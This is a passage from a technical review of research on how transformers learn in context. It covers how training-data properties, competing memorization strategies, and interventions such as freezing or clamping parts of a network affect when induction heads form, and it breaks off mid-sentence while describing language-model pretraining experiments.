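This doesn't contradict the sudden learning that Gopalani and Hu found with linear attention, because a solution can change gradually with the amount of data and still appear suddenly during a single run. Lavie and colleagues conclude that the softmax transition gives no advance signal as the data increase, but Gopalani and Hu saw attention improve well before the loss fell during a run. In Reddy's formula, attention to the correct label is only 8% shortly before the jump, but the readout and matching strengths have been growing steadily since the start.

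## Experiments that vary the training data

The training data strongly affects whether a network solves the item-label task by memorizing labels or by copying them from the context. Chan and colleagues showed this in 2022 by changing the training sequences of a 12-layer transformer while keeping its design fixed.

The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. In a bursty sequence, the query's character appeared in three of the eight context pairs. A second character also appeared three times, so the network couldn't succeed by repeating the most common label. In a non-bursty sequence, all the characters came at random from the whole set, so the context almost never contained the answer.

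In the test of in-context learning, the context held four drawings each of two unfamiliar characters. Chan and colleagues compared only the model's scores for the two labels shown, so random guessing would be right half the time, compared with 1 time in 1,600 in the usual test of in-weights learning.

| Change to the training data | In-context accuracy | In-weights accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| More bursty sequences | rises | falls |
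| More classes, from 100 to 12,800 | rises | falls |
| More variation within each class | rises | falls |
| More unequal class frequencies | falls | rises for the most common classes |

In-context learning improved when the drawings within a class varied more, which surprised Chan and colleagues because varied drawings make the task harder. They compared classes that consisted of one drawing, one drawing with random noise, and all 20 drawings. The variation evidently interfered more with memorizing labels than with copying them from the context. In-context learning also improved when each class had several possible labels and each sequence used one of them, chosen at random. A memorized label is then often wrong, but the context still shows the right one.

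With more classes, each class appears less often in training, but this explains only part of the effect. Even after the same number of exposures per class, the network with 1,600 classes had memorized much less. The result for 12,800 classes needs more caution because Chan and colleagues made the extra classes by rotating and mirroring characters, some of which look the same afterwards. The same image could therefore have several labels, which by itself favors in-context learning.

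In the last row of the table, the frequency of the class with rank $x$ is proportional to $1/x^s$, a pattern known as Zipf's law. English words follow it with $s$ close to 1. At $s = 1$, the ten most common of 12,800 classes supply 29% of the items, and the network memorized those ten and could also copy the labels of unfamiliar classes. With equal frequencies it could only copy, and with a much steeper distribution it lost that ability. It did not memorize the rarer classes at any value of $s$.

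The architecture matters too. Recurrent networks of the same depth and size, trained on the same kind of data, never performed above chance on the in-context test.

### The same effects in two layers

Reddy repeated these comparisons in the network with two single-head attention layers, starting with 1,024 equally common classes, one item from the query's class in each context, and slight variation within classes. Changing one setting at a time reproduced Chan and colleagues' pattern, including the coexistence of both abilities at $s = 1$.

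When the context never contained the query's class, the small network memorized every label, so a lack of capacity cannot explain why it failed to memorize when the context did contain a match. Reddy suggests that the network learns to copy and to memorize independently, at different speeds, until the loss is close to zero. If it learns to copy first, little error remains to drive memorization, which then stops. Extra classes and variation slow down memorization, while extra matching items speed up copying. Nguyen and Reddy took up this idea in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024), which attributes the switch between the two solutions to their different learning speeds.

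If the race explanation is right, the two solutions should be able to coexist when the task requires both. Reddy tested this by training a network on a mix of sequences. Some had new classes with random labels, so the network could solve them only by copying, while others required memorized labels. The network learned both solutions.

Reddy's network always ended up memorizing if any of its training sequences were non-bursty, which seems to conflict with the earlier finding by Chan and colleagues of strong in-context learning when 10% of sequences were non-bursty. Copying can't solve the non-bursty sequences, so it can't be the final solution on its own. Chan and colleagues' larger networks may have been further from the end of their training, and some of them did drift from copying towards memorizing.

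Reddy also tested contexts that each contain all eight possible labels. The network with the hand-written induction head learned to copy in two of six runs. The other four slowly converged to a worse solution, which is consistent with the saddle point in the three-parameter loss. The full network was also unreliable.

### Rare and changing triggers

Rare triggers delay in-context learning on the trigger task, although rare classes promote it on the item-label task. Bietti and colleagues trained their simplified two-layer network on batches of 512 fresh sequences, each 256 characters long. The induction head formed more slowly when there were fewer triggers, when the fixed triggers were rare characters, and when the triggers changed between sequences.

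Since the weights can't store a trigger's changing output, making the triggers rarer removes examples of copying without weakening any competitor.

Bietti and colleagues infer from the recall of the individual memories that having few or rare triggers mainly slows learning of the output matrix, which is trained on fewer output characters. Triggers that change seem to slow learning of the attention matrices instead, because the matching matrix has to store an association for every character that could be a trigger.

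Another experiment varied how each trigger's output was chosen. In one condition the output was arbitrary, with every character equally likely. In the other, it was drawn from the fixed bigram model, so it was usually a plausible successor to the trigger. Networks trained on plausible outputs were less accurate when tested on arbitrary ones. Networks trained on arbitrary outputs had good accuracy on both kinds and needed little additional training.

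### How memorized associations slow the induction head

Musat and colleagues proved part of this account in 2026, using the low-dimensional subspace described earlier. In their task, a share $f_r$ of the tokens is so rare that the network never sees the same one twice. Each common token has a usual successor, which the network can memorize in its weights, but in a share $f_v$ of cases it has a different successor, which the network can learn only from the context.

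In their experiments, the network memorized the usual successors before the induction head formed. If $g$ is the population gradient that the induction head would receive without these memorized associations, the gradient it receives with them is approximately

$$\bigl(f_r + (1 - f_r)\,f_v\bigr)\, g .$$

This happens because the cross-entropy gradient depends on the network's errors. Suppose $f_r = f_v = 0.1$. Out of 100 queries, 10 have a rare token, 9 have a common token with an unusual successor, and 81 have a common token with its usual successor. The memorized associations already predict those 81 correctly, so only the other 19 train the induction head, and the head's gradient falls to 19% of its former size. If the associations were in place from the start, ordinary gradient descent would need about 5.3 times as long to form the head. If $f_r$ and $f_v$ were both zero, the head would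 get almost no gradient.

This approximation requires a large vocabulary and firmly memorized associations. For a vocabulary of size $|\mathcal V|$, the error is of order $|\mathcal V| e^{-\delta} + 1/|\mathcal V|$, where $\delta$ is the memory's score for the usual successor. With 1,000 tokens, the first term is 0.91 for $\delta = 7$ but only 0.006 for $\delta = 12$. The suppression therefore takes full effect only when $\delta$ is well above $\log |\mathcal V|$.

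Musat and colleagues connect $f_v$ with the within-class variation that Chan and colleagues studied. But $f_v$ corresponds more closely to Chan and colleagues' experiment with several labels per class, since both make the memorized answer wrong some of the time. Varying the drawings within a class doesn't change the right answer, and probably helps in-context learning by delaying memorization, which the theorem assumes is already complete.

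A second theorem covers burstiness, the number of times $b$ that the pair answering the query appears in the context. The induction head's gradient is about $b$ times as large as with a single copy, because each copy contributes the same signal and unrelated pairs contribute nothing on average. The softmax denominator hardly changes as long as unrelated pairs dominate the context. For $n$ pairs in total, the relative error is of order $b/n$, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover the sequences of Chan and colleagues, in which three of eight pairs matched the query. Where both theorems apply, a burstiness of about five would make up for the suppression in the example above.

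Repetition also shortens the plateau in the single-layer model of Zucchet and colleagues, where attention must learn to select one relevant vector among $T$. If that vector appears $b$ times, its initial share of the attention rises from $1/T$ to about $b/T$. The attention and the readout then both grow about $b$ times faster early in training, so the plateau is about $b$ times shorter.

### In-context learning that fades

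An induction head can also lose its influence after it forms. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained the 12-layer network of the 2022 study for up to 50 million updates instead of 500,000. All the sequences were bursty, so copying was enough to solve the task. In-context accuracy still disappeared after peaking, while in-weights accuracy slowly increased and the training loss kept falling.

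Training on more classes gave in-context learning a higher peak and a slower decline. Singh and colleagues compared the effect of more classes with that of more variation within each class, keeping the total at 256,000 image-label pairs. Training on 12,800 classes of 20 images preserved in-context learning much better than training on 1,600 classes of 160 images. Beyond a certain point, extra variation within classes lowered the peak. A Zipf exponent of 1 delayed both the peak and the decline, and with an exponent of 2 in-context learning never appeared.

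They attribute the decline to softmax attention never matching perfectly. The copied answer always contains some contribution from other positions, so memorized labels can reduce the cross-entropy loss a little further. In line with this, a moderate penalty on large weights prevented the decline for as long as they trained. The penalty worked when they applied it to the feed-forward layers or the image encoder, but not when they applied it to the attention layers alone. In-weights learning therefore seems to depend on large weights outside the attention layers.

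In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) found that after in-context learning faded, a two-layer attention-only network with eight heads per layer used its weights to pick out one of the labels in the context. They call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning. The previous account had assumed that memorized labels simply replace copying. Each context contained only two item-label pairs, drawn from 12,800 classes. The network performed barely above chance when the correct label was missing from the context, but it chose correctly when that label was present next to the wrong item.

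Both strategies use the same second-layer heads to copy a label to the output. During in-context learning, the first layer contains previous-token heads. Later, these heads make each token attend to itself, and the second layer selects a label by that label's own identity, much like the skip-trigrams described earlier. When Singh and colleagues inserted the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, behavior hardly changed except in versions from the initial plateau. The switch must therefore happen mainly in the first layer.

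The shared heads help in-context learning to form. When every sequence has new random labels, only copying works, and the network stayed on a long plateau when trained on such data. It learned quickly once it received the final second layer of the earlier network, in which copying had already faded. That layer might still have contained traces of copying, so the researchers repeated the test with second layers from a network whose training data had never rewarded copying. Of these, only layers saved after about 10 to 32 million sequences also led to fast learning.

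This result contradicts the idea that the network learns the two solutions independently. It is compatible with the gradient-suppression theorem, in which memorized associations delay the induction head, because the theorem covers a different kind of competitor. In the theorem, the memory is a direct link from the current token to its usual successor and shares no attention head with the induction circuit. In the experiment, learning the competing strategy also trains one of the circuit's two layers. That strategy still becomes an obstacle once the network has fully learned it, since networks that reached that point never switched to copying.

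Singh and colleagues summarize the interaction in a small loss function:

$$\Bigl(\|u_1^* \otimes v^* \otimes w^* - u_1 \otimes v \otimes w\|^2 + \mu\Bigr)\,\|u_2^* \otimes v^* \otimes w^* - u_2 \otimes v \otimes w\|^2 + \lambda\,\|u_1 \otimes u_2\|^2 .$$

The vectors $v$ and $w$ stand for the shared parts, $u_1$ for the first layer's role in copying and $u_2$ for its role in the other strategy. Stars mark the target values. The symbol $\otimes$ denotes a tensor product, so each strategy works only when all three of its vectors are right. The last term penalizes having both $u_1$ and $u_2$ at once.

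In the simulation, $u_2$ has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20, which makes copying faster to learn. But copying alone can't bring the loss to zero because $\mu$ is positive. The network first learns to copy, then stops copying as $u_2$ catches up.

In the toy model, the faster strategy would last if $\mu$ were zero. Singh and colleagues reasoned that copying would lose its disadvantage if the matching item in the context were identical to the query, and trained networks on such data. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer network and showed no sign of decline in a 12-layer one. This experiment came from the toy model and its outcome was not known in advance, so it supports the model better than the model's resemblance to the training curves does.

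The same experiment may explain why in-context learning never faded in Reddy's two-layer network. Reddy suspected that larger networks slowly memorize a finite training set, but Singh and colleagues later found the decline in a network that also had just two layers. Their drawings also vary much more than Reddy's data, where two items of the same class usually have an inner product of about 0.99 and are nearly identical.

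### Markov chains from a finite set

The experiments in earlier sections mostly drew a new Markov chain for every sequence, which made memorizing chains useless. Park, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *Competition Dynamics Shape Algorithmic Phases of In-Context Learning*, instead drew a fixed set of between 4 and 2,048 chains before training and reused them. Each sequence was a fresh 512-token sample from one of these ten-state chains. A two-layer transformer could therefore memorize the transition matrices, infer from the context which chain was in use, and predict from the stored matrix.

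Park and colleagues compared the network with four strategies, each of which has an exact formula.

| | From token frequencies | From transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate from the context alone | unigram predictor | bigram predictor |
| Retrieve stored chains | unigram retrieval | bigram retrieval |

If the stored chains are equally common, bigram retrieval predicts

$$\Pr(z_{T+1} = j) = \frac{\sum_n L_n\, P^{(n)}_{z_T j}}{\sum_n L_n}, \qquad L_n = \prod_{t=2}^{T} P^{(n)}_{z_{t-1} z_t},$$

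where $P^{(n)}$ is the matrix of chain $n$ and $L_n$ is the probability it gives to the observed transitions. Unigram retrieval replaces $L_n$ with the product of the chain's long-run frequencies for the observed tokens.

Suppose two chains are stored, each with two states. Chain A repeats its current state with probability 0.8, and chain B with probability 0.2. For the context 1, 1, 1, 2, the values of $L_n$ are 0.128 for A and 0.032 for B, so bigram retrieval gives A a weight of 0.8. It predicts another 2 with probability $0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$. The smoothed bigram predictor gives 0.5 because the context contains no move out of state 2. Retrieval needs less context because a move out of any state helps to identify the chain. But it fails on new chains. If the true repeat probability were 0.6, retrieval would put almost all its weight on chain A in a long context and predict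 a repeat with probability close to 0.8, while the bigram predictor would approach 0.6.

To tell the four strategies apart, Park and colleagues shuffled the context, which preserves token frequencies but destroys transitions. They also checked whether the network's predictions for a new chain were closer to the training matrices than to an equal number of random ones. A weighted average of the strategies' predictions matched the network's almost perfectly throughout training.

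After 839 updates, networks trained on few chains predicted those chains well and new ones badly. The error on new chains dropped abruptly at about 64 training chains, and above that number it was almost the same as the error on training chains. In-context learning could still fade with further training. With 128 chains, an induction head formed after about 600 updates and the error on new chains fell, but it later rose again as the network moved towards bigram retrieval. Park and colleagues could reconstruct training matrices from the feed-forward neurons during the retrieval stages, but not while the network was using the bigram predictor.

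Quadrupling the width of the residual stream multiplied the number of chains needed for the bigram predictor by 16, to 1,024. This fits the idea that larger networks memorize faster. But Singh and colleagues found in 2023 that wider networks keep their in-context learning longer on the item-label task, which they attributed to less competition for space in the residual stream. Width evidently has more than one effect, and neither study is enough to predict which will dominate on a new task.

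With two states instead of ten, the bigram predictor almost never appeared, even with 2,048 chains. A two-state chain has two free probabilities and a ten-state chain has 90, so storing 2,048 two-state chains takes fewer numbers than storing 64 ten-state chains. The distinction between the strategies also matters less with two states, because the stored chains are so close together that the nearest one typically differs from a new chain by about 0.01, less than the error in estimating a transition probability from 512 tokens.

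### Two thresholds for the number of chains

Gibson and colleagues examined the same competition in 2026 and found evidence for two thresholds. Below the first, the network memorizes the chains and never learns the bigram predictor. Between the two, it learns the bigram predictor and later replaces it with retrieval. Above the second, it appears to keep the bigram predictor indefinitely.

The proposed explanation for the first threshold is a race between memorizing the chains and forming an induction head. Above the threshold, the number of chains doesn't affect when the bigram predictor appears, but memorizing more chains takes longer, so with enough chains the induction head forms first. This agrees with Reddy's explanation for the item-label task.

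The second threshold, $K_2$, seems to reflect limited capacity. When the number of chains $K$ exceeded $K_2$, the network didn't seem able to store and retrieve any individual chain reliably. As $K$ approaches $K_2$ from below, the network uses the bigram predictor for longer, with the period growing roughly as $(K_2 - K)^{-2}$.

Both bigram circuits use a previous-token head, but in the retrieval circuit the second layer averages broadly over the context to represent the whole chain, and later layers turn this representation into the stored transition probabilities. The network thus keeps the first layer's attention pattern and changes the second layer's. This is the reverse of what happened in the two-layer item-label network of Singh and colleagues, so which parts two strategies share depends on the task.

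### A trade-off between loss and complexity

A race explains which solution appears first but doesn't directly give the time when one replaces the other. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) derives a formula for this time from general assumptions about learning. The simplest of its three tasks replaces each Markov chain with an urn of balls of several types, and the network predicts the next ball from those already drawn. The other two tasks are linear regression and a version of the item-label task.

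For each task they defined a memorizing predictor, which knows the tasks used in training, and a generalizing predictor, which knows only the distribution they came from. For urns, the generalizing predictor is the frequency of each ball type with pseudo-counts. They modeled the network's output as a weighted average of the two. The memorizing predictor has weight $1/(1 + e^{-\eta})$, with

$$\eta = c\,t^{\,1-a}\,\Delta L - \Delta C .$$

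Here $t$ is the number of training steps, $\Delta L$ is how much lower the memorizing predictor's training loss is, and $\Delta C$ is a penalty for its greater complexity. To estimate complexity, Wurgaft and colleagues compressed the code and data that each predictor needs and measured the file size. The power of $t$ comes from the assumption that loss falls as a power law during training.

At first the penalty dominates, which favors the simpler, generalizing predictor. The evidence for the memorizing predictor accumulates with training, and the two have equal weight when

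$$t = \left(\frac{\Delta C}{c\,\Delta L}\right)^{1/(1-a)} .$$

More training tasks increase $\Delta C$, because the memorizing predictor must store them all. The exponent is greater than one, so the time until memorizing takes over grows faster than the penalty. If $a$ were 0.5, doubling the penalty would quadruple this time. The urn experiments confirmed that this time grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks.

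For each setting, Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only $c$, $a$ and an exponent in the complexity penalty. The formula closely tracked the networks' predictions, including in conditions not used for the fit. For urns, the average rank correlation with the networks' outputs was 0.97. Wider feed-forward layers made the networks memorize more, which appeared in the fit as a smaller complexity penalty.

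The formula treats both predictors as available from the start, so it doesn't explain the delay before an induction head forms. It also doesn't include a capacity limit. In the formula, the memorizing predictor eventually takes over as long as it has a lower training loss, although the time this takes tends to infinity as the two predictors become more alike. Even with many tasks, the trained networks drifted slowly towards memorizing.

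Gibson and colleagues, by contrast, expect generalization to last forever once the number of chains exceeds some finite threshold. A finite training run can't easily distinguish permanent generalization from generalization that ends very late. In the urn experiments, the last two transitions came later than the formula predicted. Wurgaft and colleagues attribute the delay to their learning-rate schedule, but a network close to its capacity limit would show a similar delay.

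## Experiments that intervene during training

Most of the measurements so far come from training runs without interventions. They show which parts of a network change together, but not whether one change causes another. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites experiments that remove parts of a trained network as evidence that induction heads support in-context learning. These experiments show what the trained network uses, which may differ from what it needed to form the circuit. To find out what it needed, researchers have to intervene during training.

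### Freezing one matrix at a time

Bietti and colleagues intervened during the training of their simplified transformer for the trigger task, in which each trained matrix has one function. The matrix $W_K^1$ directs attention to the previous token, $W_K^2$ matches triggers, and $W_O^2$ turns the retrieved token into a prediction. They removed the feed-forward layer and computed the loss only on output characters from each trigger's second appearance onward, which an induction head can predict perfectly. In each run, they froze some of the matrices at their random initial values for 300 updates and then let them train.

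They followed each matrix with a recall probe. If the matrix should store the pairs $(i,j)$ in a set $\mathcal M$, so that its target is $W_* = \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal M} v_j u_i^\top$, the recall of the trained matrix $\hat W$ is

$$R(\hat W, W_*) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal M|} \sum_{(i,j) \in \mathcal M} \mathbf 1\Bigl\{\arg\max_{j'}\, v_{j'}^\top \hat W u_i = j\Bigr\} .$$

Recall is 1 when the right partner has the highest score for every input. The metric ignores the size of the scores, so an attention matrix can have perfect recall even if its scores are too small to produce sharp attention.

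While $W_O^2$ was frozen, neither attention matrix learned anything. This makes sense because a random output matrix maps even the right character to an arbitrary prediction, so attending to that character more brings no consistent benefit. $W_O^2$, however, learned the correct associations while both attention layers still averaged over the context, though the network's predictions remained poor. The three-step theorem imposes this order, with $W_O^2$ learning before the attention matrices, and the freezing runs show that the opposite order fails.

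The evidence about the two attention layers is weaker. $W_K^2$ was easier to learn with $W_K^1$ frozen than $W_K^1$ was with $W_K^2$ frozen. Training both together seemed better still, possibly because each improves the other's gradient.

Recall in $W_K^1$ also rose much sooner for the first 64 positions than for later ones. This fits the earlier point that triggers usually first appear early. For example, a character that makes up 5% of the text has roughly a 96% chance of appearing within the first 64 positions.

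Freezing a matrix isolates a function only if that matrix alone performs it. When Bietti and colleagues gave each layer four heads, one first-layer head did most of the copying, but several second-layer heads shared the induction head's role.

### Clamping activations at their ideal values

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) intervened on activations instead of weights. They computed what a part of the circuit would output if it worked perfectly, inserted that output at every training step, and let gradient descent train the rest. They call this clamping and compare it to optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control the activity of chosen neurons.

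The task had two item-label pairs followed by a query. The items were images from 50 classes, and each sequence used labels assigned at random from a set of five, so the network couldn't memorize which label went with which class. The network had two attention layers with eight heads each. It soon reached a plateau at 50% accuracy, where it guessed between the two labels in the context, and then improved abruptly to 99.99%.

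Fixing weights was unreliable. When Singh and colleagues gave a new network the first-layer weights of a trained one, it learned much faster if both had started from the same initialization than if they had not. Different trained networks write the copied item into different directions of the residual stream, and the second layer has to learn where to read it. With clamped activations, the result doesn't depend on the directions used by one particular network.

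The clamps worked as follows:

- For previous-token attention, one first-layer head put all its attention on the preceding token.
- For the whole first layer, the second layer computed its attention from a sequence in which each token's predecessor had replaced it, and then applied that attention to the original tokens.
- For matching, a second-layer head put all its attention on the correct label.
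- For copying, the second layer's attention scores for the two labels served directly as the network's output scores, and all other labels were ruled out.

| Clamped | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop |
| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Similar plateau and drop |
| Whole first layer | Matching and copying | Drop about 0.4 times as long |
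| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, drop about 0.25 times as long |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues concluded that three subcircuits interact: the first layer's attending and copying, the second layer's matching, and the copying of the label to the output, which earlier work had mostly treated as easy. The three correspond to the previous-token, matching and readout strengths of the reduced models, so the clamps provide causal evidence for a division that Reddy had inferred from training curves. However, no clamp isolated the first layer, so the claim that it learns smoothly is inferred from the other cases.

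### Why the parts improve suddenly

A product of three numbers reproduces the pattern. Singh and colleagues used vectors, but the effect is already visible with single numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and the loss

$$L = \tfrac12\,(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{da}{dt} = (1 - abc)\,bc .$$

If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, then $da/dt = 1 - a$, and $a$ approaches its target exponentially with no plateau. If all three start at 0.01, each gradient contains the product of two tiny numbers, so they take about 98 units of time to reach 0.5. Clamping one of them at 1 cuts this to about 4 units, and clamping two cuts it to 0.7. A long plateau followed by sudden improvement can therefore occur even when each part would learn quickly and smoothly with the others already in place.

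This also reveals a weakness of progress measures like Reddy's. Singh and colleagues took saved versions of an ordinary network, gave each one perfect second-layer attention, and measured the loss, which should isolate the quality of copying. The loss dropped suddenly over the course of training, although copying improves smoothly when the network learns it with perfect attention from the start. In the ordinary run, copying doesn't improve until the other parts develop, so someone who had only the progress measure could wrongly conclude that copying is inherently learned suddenly.

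The clamps also separated the effects of classes and labels. Adding either delayed the phase change in the full network. With the other subcircuits clamped, more classes slowed matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. The delay from extra classes does not contradict the finding by Chan and colleagues that more classes promote in-context learning, because in their task extra classes also hindered memorization of labels, and no memorization occurred here.

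The main results about subcircuits held for five initializations. The number of labels had a less regular effect, since a network with 15 labels sometimes learned as quickly as one with 10.

### What the spare heads do

All eight second-layer heads came to favor the correct label to some extent. Removing the strongest from the trained network left accuracy at about 98%, and removing any other single head hardly changed accuracy. Removing one head at a time can understate a head's importance, so Singh and colleagues also removed every second-layer head but one. The strongest head alone still reached 98%, and another alone reached 75%. The heads' contributions add up, so the weaker ones together can replace the strongest.

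To test whether training needs the spare heads, researchers kept only one second-layer head active from the first update. Each of the eight heads learned the task on its own, but later than the full network did. When they trained the strongest head with one other head, the loss curve was almost the same as with all eight. Extra heads therefore speed up learning, even though the finished network can work without them.

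The strongest head was also the fastest to learn on its own, but the heads did not emerge in order of their individual learning speeds. The second head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest on its own, so the presence of one head must affect how the others learn.

The first layer had three previous-token heads, each of which could feed into at least one of the strongest induction heads. Clamping one first-layer head to attend to the previous token barely changed the speed of learning, but clamping all eight slowed it severely. Singh and colleagues suspect that the other five first-layer heads help copy the label. Removing those five from the trained network while preserving the second layer's attention cut accuracy to 34%. The copying subcircuit therefore spans both layers.

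### Removing the unigram signal

The remaining experiments intervene on an early stage of learning by changing the data so that this stage no longer improves the network's predictions. Normally, a network trained on Markov chains spends a long time near the unigram predictor. Edelman and colleagues asked whether this stage helps the network reach the bigram predictor.

Edelman and colleagues generated two-state training chains that ranged between two extremes. At one extreme, the next state hardly depended on the current one, so the unigram predictor was nearly the best rule. At the other, both states had nearly the same probability of repeating, so they were about equally common and counting them gave no advantage over a uniform guess. They tested every network on the original chains. The networks trained with little unigram signal learned faster and had no long plateau.

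This comparison changes the bigram signal as well as the unigram signal. For two-state chains whose states repeat with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the dependence between neighboring tokens is $\lambda^2$, where $\lambda = a + b - 1$. Its average is 1/6 in the original chains, where $a$ and $b$ are independent and uniform, but 1/3 when $a = b$, the case without a unigram signal. At the opposite end of the scale, it is close to zero. The networks trained without a unigram signal therefore had about twice as much bigram signal as those trained on the original chains, which could explain part of their speed.

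Edelman and colleagues address this problem with an experiment in the version published at NeurIPS 2024. They trained one network only on chains whose states are equally common in the long run, and another on a mixture of 75% such chains and 25% sequences for which the unigram predictor is the right rule. The horizontal axis of their plot counts only chains of the first type, so at each point both networks had seen equally many of them, and the second had also seen the other sequences. The second network still learned more slowly, even on chains of the first type.

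The extra sequences must have caused the delay, but they could have done so either by keeping the network near the unigram solution or by pulling its weights away from the bigram rule throughout training. Edelman and colleagues therefore say only that the unigram solution is likely to be a distractor. They contrast this with a theory by Abbe and colleagues in which simple partial solutions speed up learning.

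### Putting every label in the context

Reddy's result on the item-label task appears to be the opposite. In that task, the model starts guessing among the context's labels and attending to labels as a group before the induction head forms. Reddy considered whether guessing leads to the induction head through attention to labels, whether attention to labels leads to it alone, or whether guessing leads to it directly.

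When Reddy held attention to labels at zero, the jump still occurred. This rules out the two routes that depend on that attention, at least for the hand-written induction head. The full network might still benefit from it.

The $L = N$ experiment tests the direct route, because guessing doesn't help when the context contains every label. As reported above, only two of six runs with the hand-written head learned the in-context solution in this experiment.

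Reddy's test also reduced the number of labels from 32 to 8, which could confound the result. But the clamping experiments suggest that fewer labels make copying easier, which should have helped the network. The failures are therefore more likely due to the loss of the guessing stage.

Singh and colleagues found a related problem in their task, whose contexts contain two labels. When there were only two labels in total, so that $L = N$ again, they sometimes saw "anti-induction" heads, which attend to the wrong label. When they clamped a head to attend this way, the network learned smoothly to copy both labels and subtract the wrong one. Reddy's worse solution also predicts by elimination, but elimination is much less effective with eight candidates than with two.

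### When a partial solution helps

Guessing among labels seems to make the induction head form reliably, while the unigram solution seems to delay it. A natural explanation is that a partial solution helps if it trains a component that the final circuit requires. Guessing among labels and the induction head both require a positive readout strength.

Several interventions support this idea. In the freezing experiment, the attention matrices could not start learning until $W_O^2$ had learned something, and $W_O^2$ could learn from a uniform average over the context. Clamping label copying, which supplies a perfect readout from the first update, shortened the phase change to about a quarter of its length. The most direct test is the 2025 layer transplant described in the previous section, where networks left their plateau after receiving a second layer that had learned a competing strategy.

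In a 2026 experiment on Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues removed a shortcut that rewards looking one position back, and previous-token attention grew more slowly at first. The shortcut was a partial solution that trained part of the induction head.

Removing the signal for the unigram solution made the networks learn faster. The explanation so far implies the opposite, because the unigram solution also turns an average over the context into a prediction, so learning it should train the readout and speed up the formation of the induction head. Two additions to the explanation are needed to account for this result.

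One difference is that Reddy's change removes the readout's early training, while Edelman and colleagues' change only weakens it. When every label appears exactly once, as in Reddy's change, the average of the context's labels is the same in every sequence, so it cannot train the readout. In Edelman and colleagues' Markov chains with $a = b$, the next token still has a correlation of $\lambda^s$ with the token $s$ steps before it. When $a$ is uniform, this averages to zero for odd $s$ but to $1/(s+1)$ for even $s$. Over the last 100 tokens, the average correlation is about 0.02, compared with 0.23 in the original chains. This signal is small, but the AdamW optimizer enlarges the steps of weights whose gradients are consistently small.

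The other addition concerns how a partial solution affects the remaining components. The minimal model of Edelman and colleagues has no readout to train. While its matching matrix is nearly uniform, the gradient favors the current token over the previous one, the opposite of what an induction head needs. In the two-layer transformer that Gibson and colleagues analyzed, the unigram circuit used the first layer's even attention, which that layer must give up to copy the previous token. Guessing among labels does not depend on the first layer's attention pattern, because a second layer that averages over the context retrieves the same labels wherever the first layer attends.

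Even guessing among labels trains some parts that the network later stops using. In the clamping study, the first layer's direct connection to the output lowered the loss during the plateau, but by the end of training, cutting that connection reduced accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

A partial solution can thus train one component of the final circuit and misdirect another, and its net effect depends on which component is the bottleneck. This account fits the experiments, but Edelman et al., Reddy, and Singh et al. changed different things in different tasks. A sharper test, which none of the three studies includes, would clamp the readout on the Markov-chain task and compare training with and without the unigram signal. If the account is right, the signal should then only do harm, because the one component it helps to train would already be in place.

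### Changing the weight of induction examples

Recent work intervenes on small language models by changing how much each token counts in the loss, which is easier in these models than clamping a component. *Patterning* (2026), by Wang and Murfet, does this for tokens that an induction head could predict. Across 16 models, reducing these tokens' influence to near zero almost entirely prevented induction heads from forming. Giving them extra weight made the heads form sooner and match earlier tokens more strongly. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) also masks part of the loss to suppress induction behavior throughout training. Induction heads in these models therefore depend on the loss continuing to reward copying, and training on the rest of ordinary text does not easily produce them.

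The timing of the reward matters too. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) gave induction tokens extra weight only during short windows within the first 6,000 updates. To predict when this would help, it used an influence function, which estimates how learning from one token affects the loss on another. In early windows, when the estimate indicated that induction tokens interfered with one another, the extra weight delayed the induction head or prevented it from forming. In later windows, such as updates 4,000 to 4,500, it made the head's score rise rapidly.

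Examples of copying may teach the network something else if they come before the components of an induction head have begun to form. This would explain the early failures better than the idea that a network simply needs enough such examples. The experiment doesn't identify those components. Its results are consistent with the faster learning in *Patterning*, where the extra weight was not confined to an early window, so a later benefit could outweigh any early harm.

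## Induction heads in the pretraining of language models

Researchers saw induction heads form suddenly in language models before anyone had a solvable model of the process. Researchers can use later measurements on language models to check what the solvable models imply about the order, timing and causes of this change.

### The phase change

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training on text, mostly web pages and books. The smaller models had between one and six layers, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters.

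The in-context learning score is the average loss at the 500th token of a passage minus the average loss at the 50th. A strongly negative score means the model makes good use of the 450 tokens in between. The test for induction heads gives each model a string of 25 random tokens repeated four times. A head's prefix-matching score is the average attention it pays to the tokens that followed earlier copies of the current token. An induction head must also raise the logit of the token it attends to.

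Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The gap then grew quickly to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token is about 1.5 times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same period, after roughly 1 to 3 billion tokens in the small models and 2.5 to 5 billion in the larger ones. The loss curve also had a small bump there, where the loss briefly fell faster. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

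The predictions changed as one would expect from copying. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, the models got better at completing "Dursleys" after its first appearance. They got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier in the text.

After the phase change, the gap was about 0.4 nats in models of every size. Large models still use context better than small ones, but the score leaves out the first ten tokens of a passage, where most of their advantage appears.

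### Causal evidence in small models

Induction heads and in-context learning could appear together because both depend on something else. For instance, the model might be learning a general ability to combine its layers, which would allow many other circuits to form at the same time.

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that one layer could do the work of two. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at every position with the key before it:

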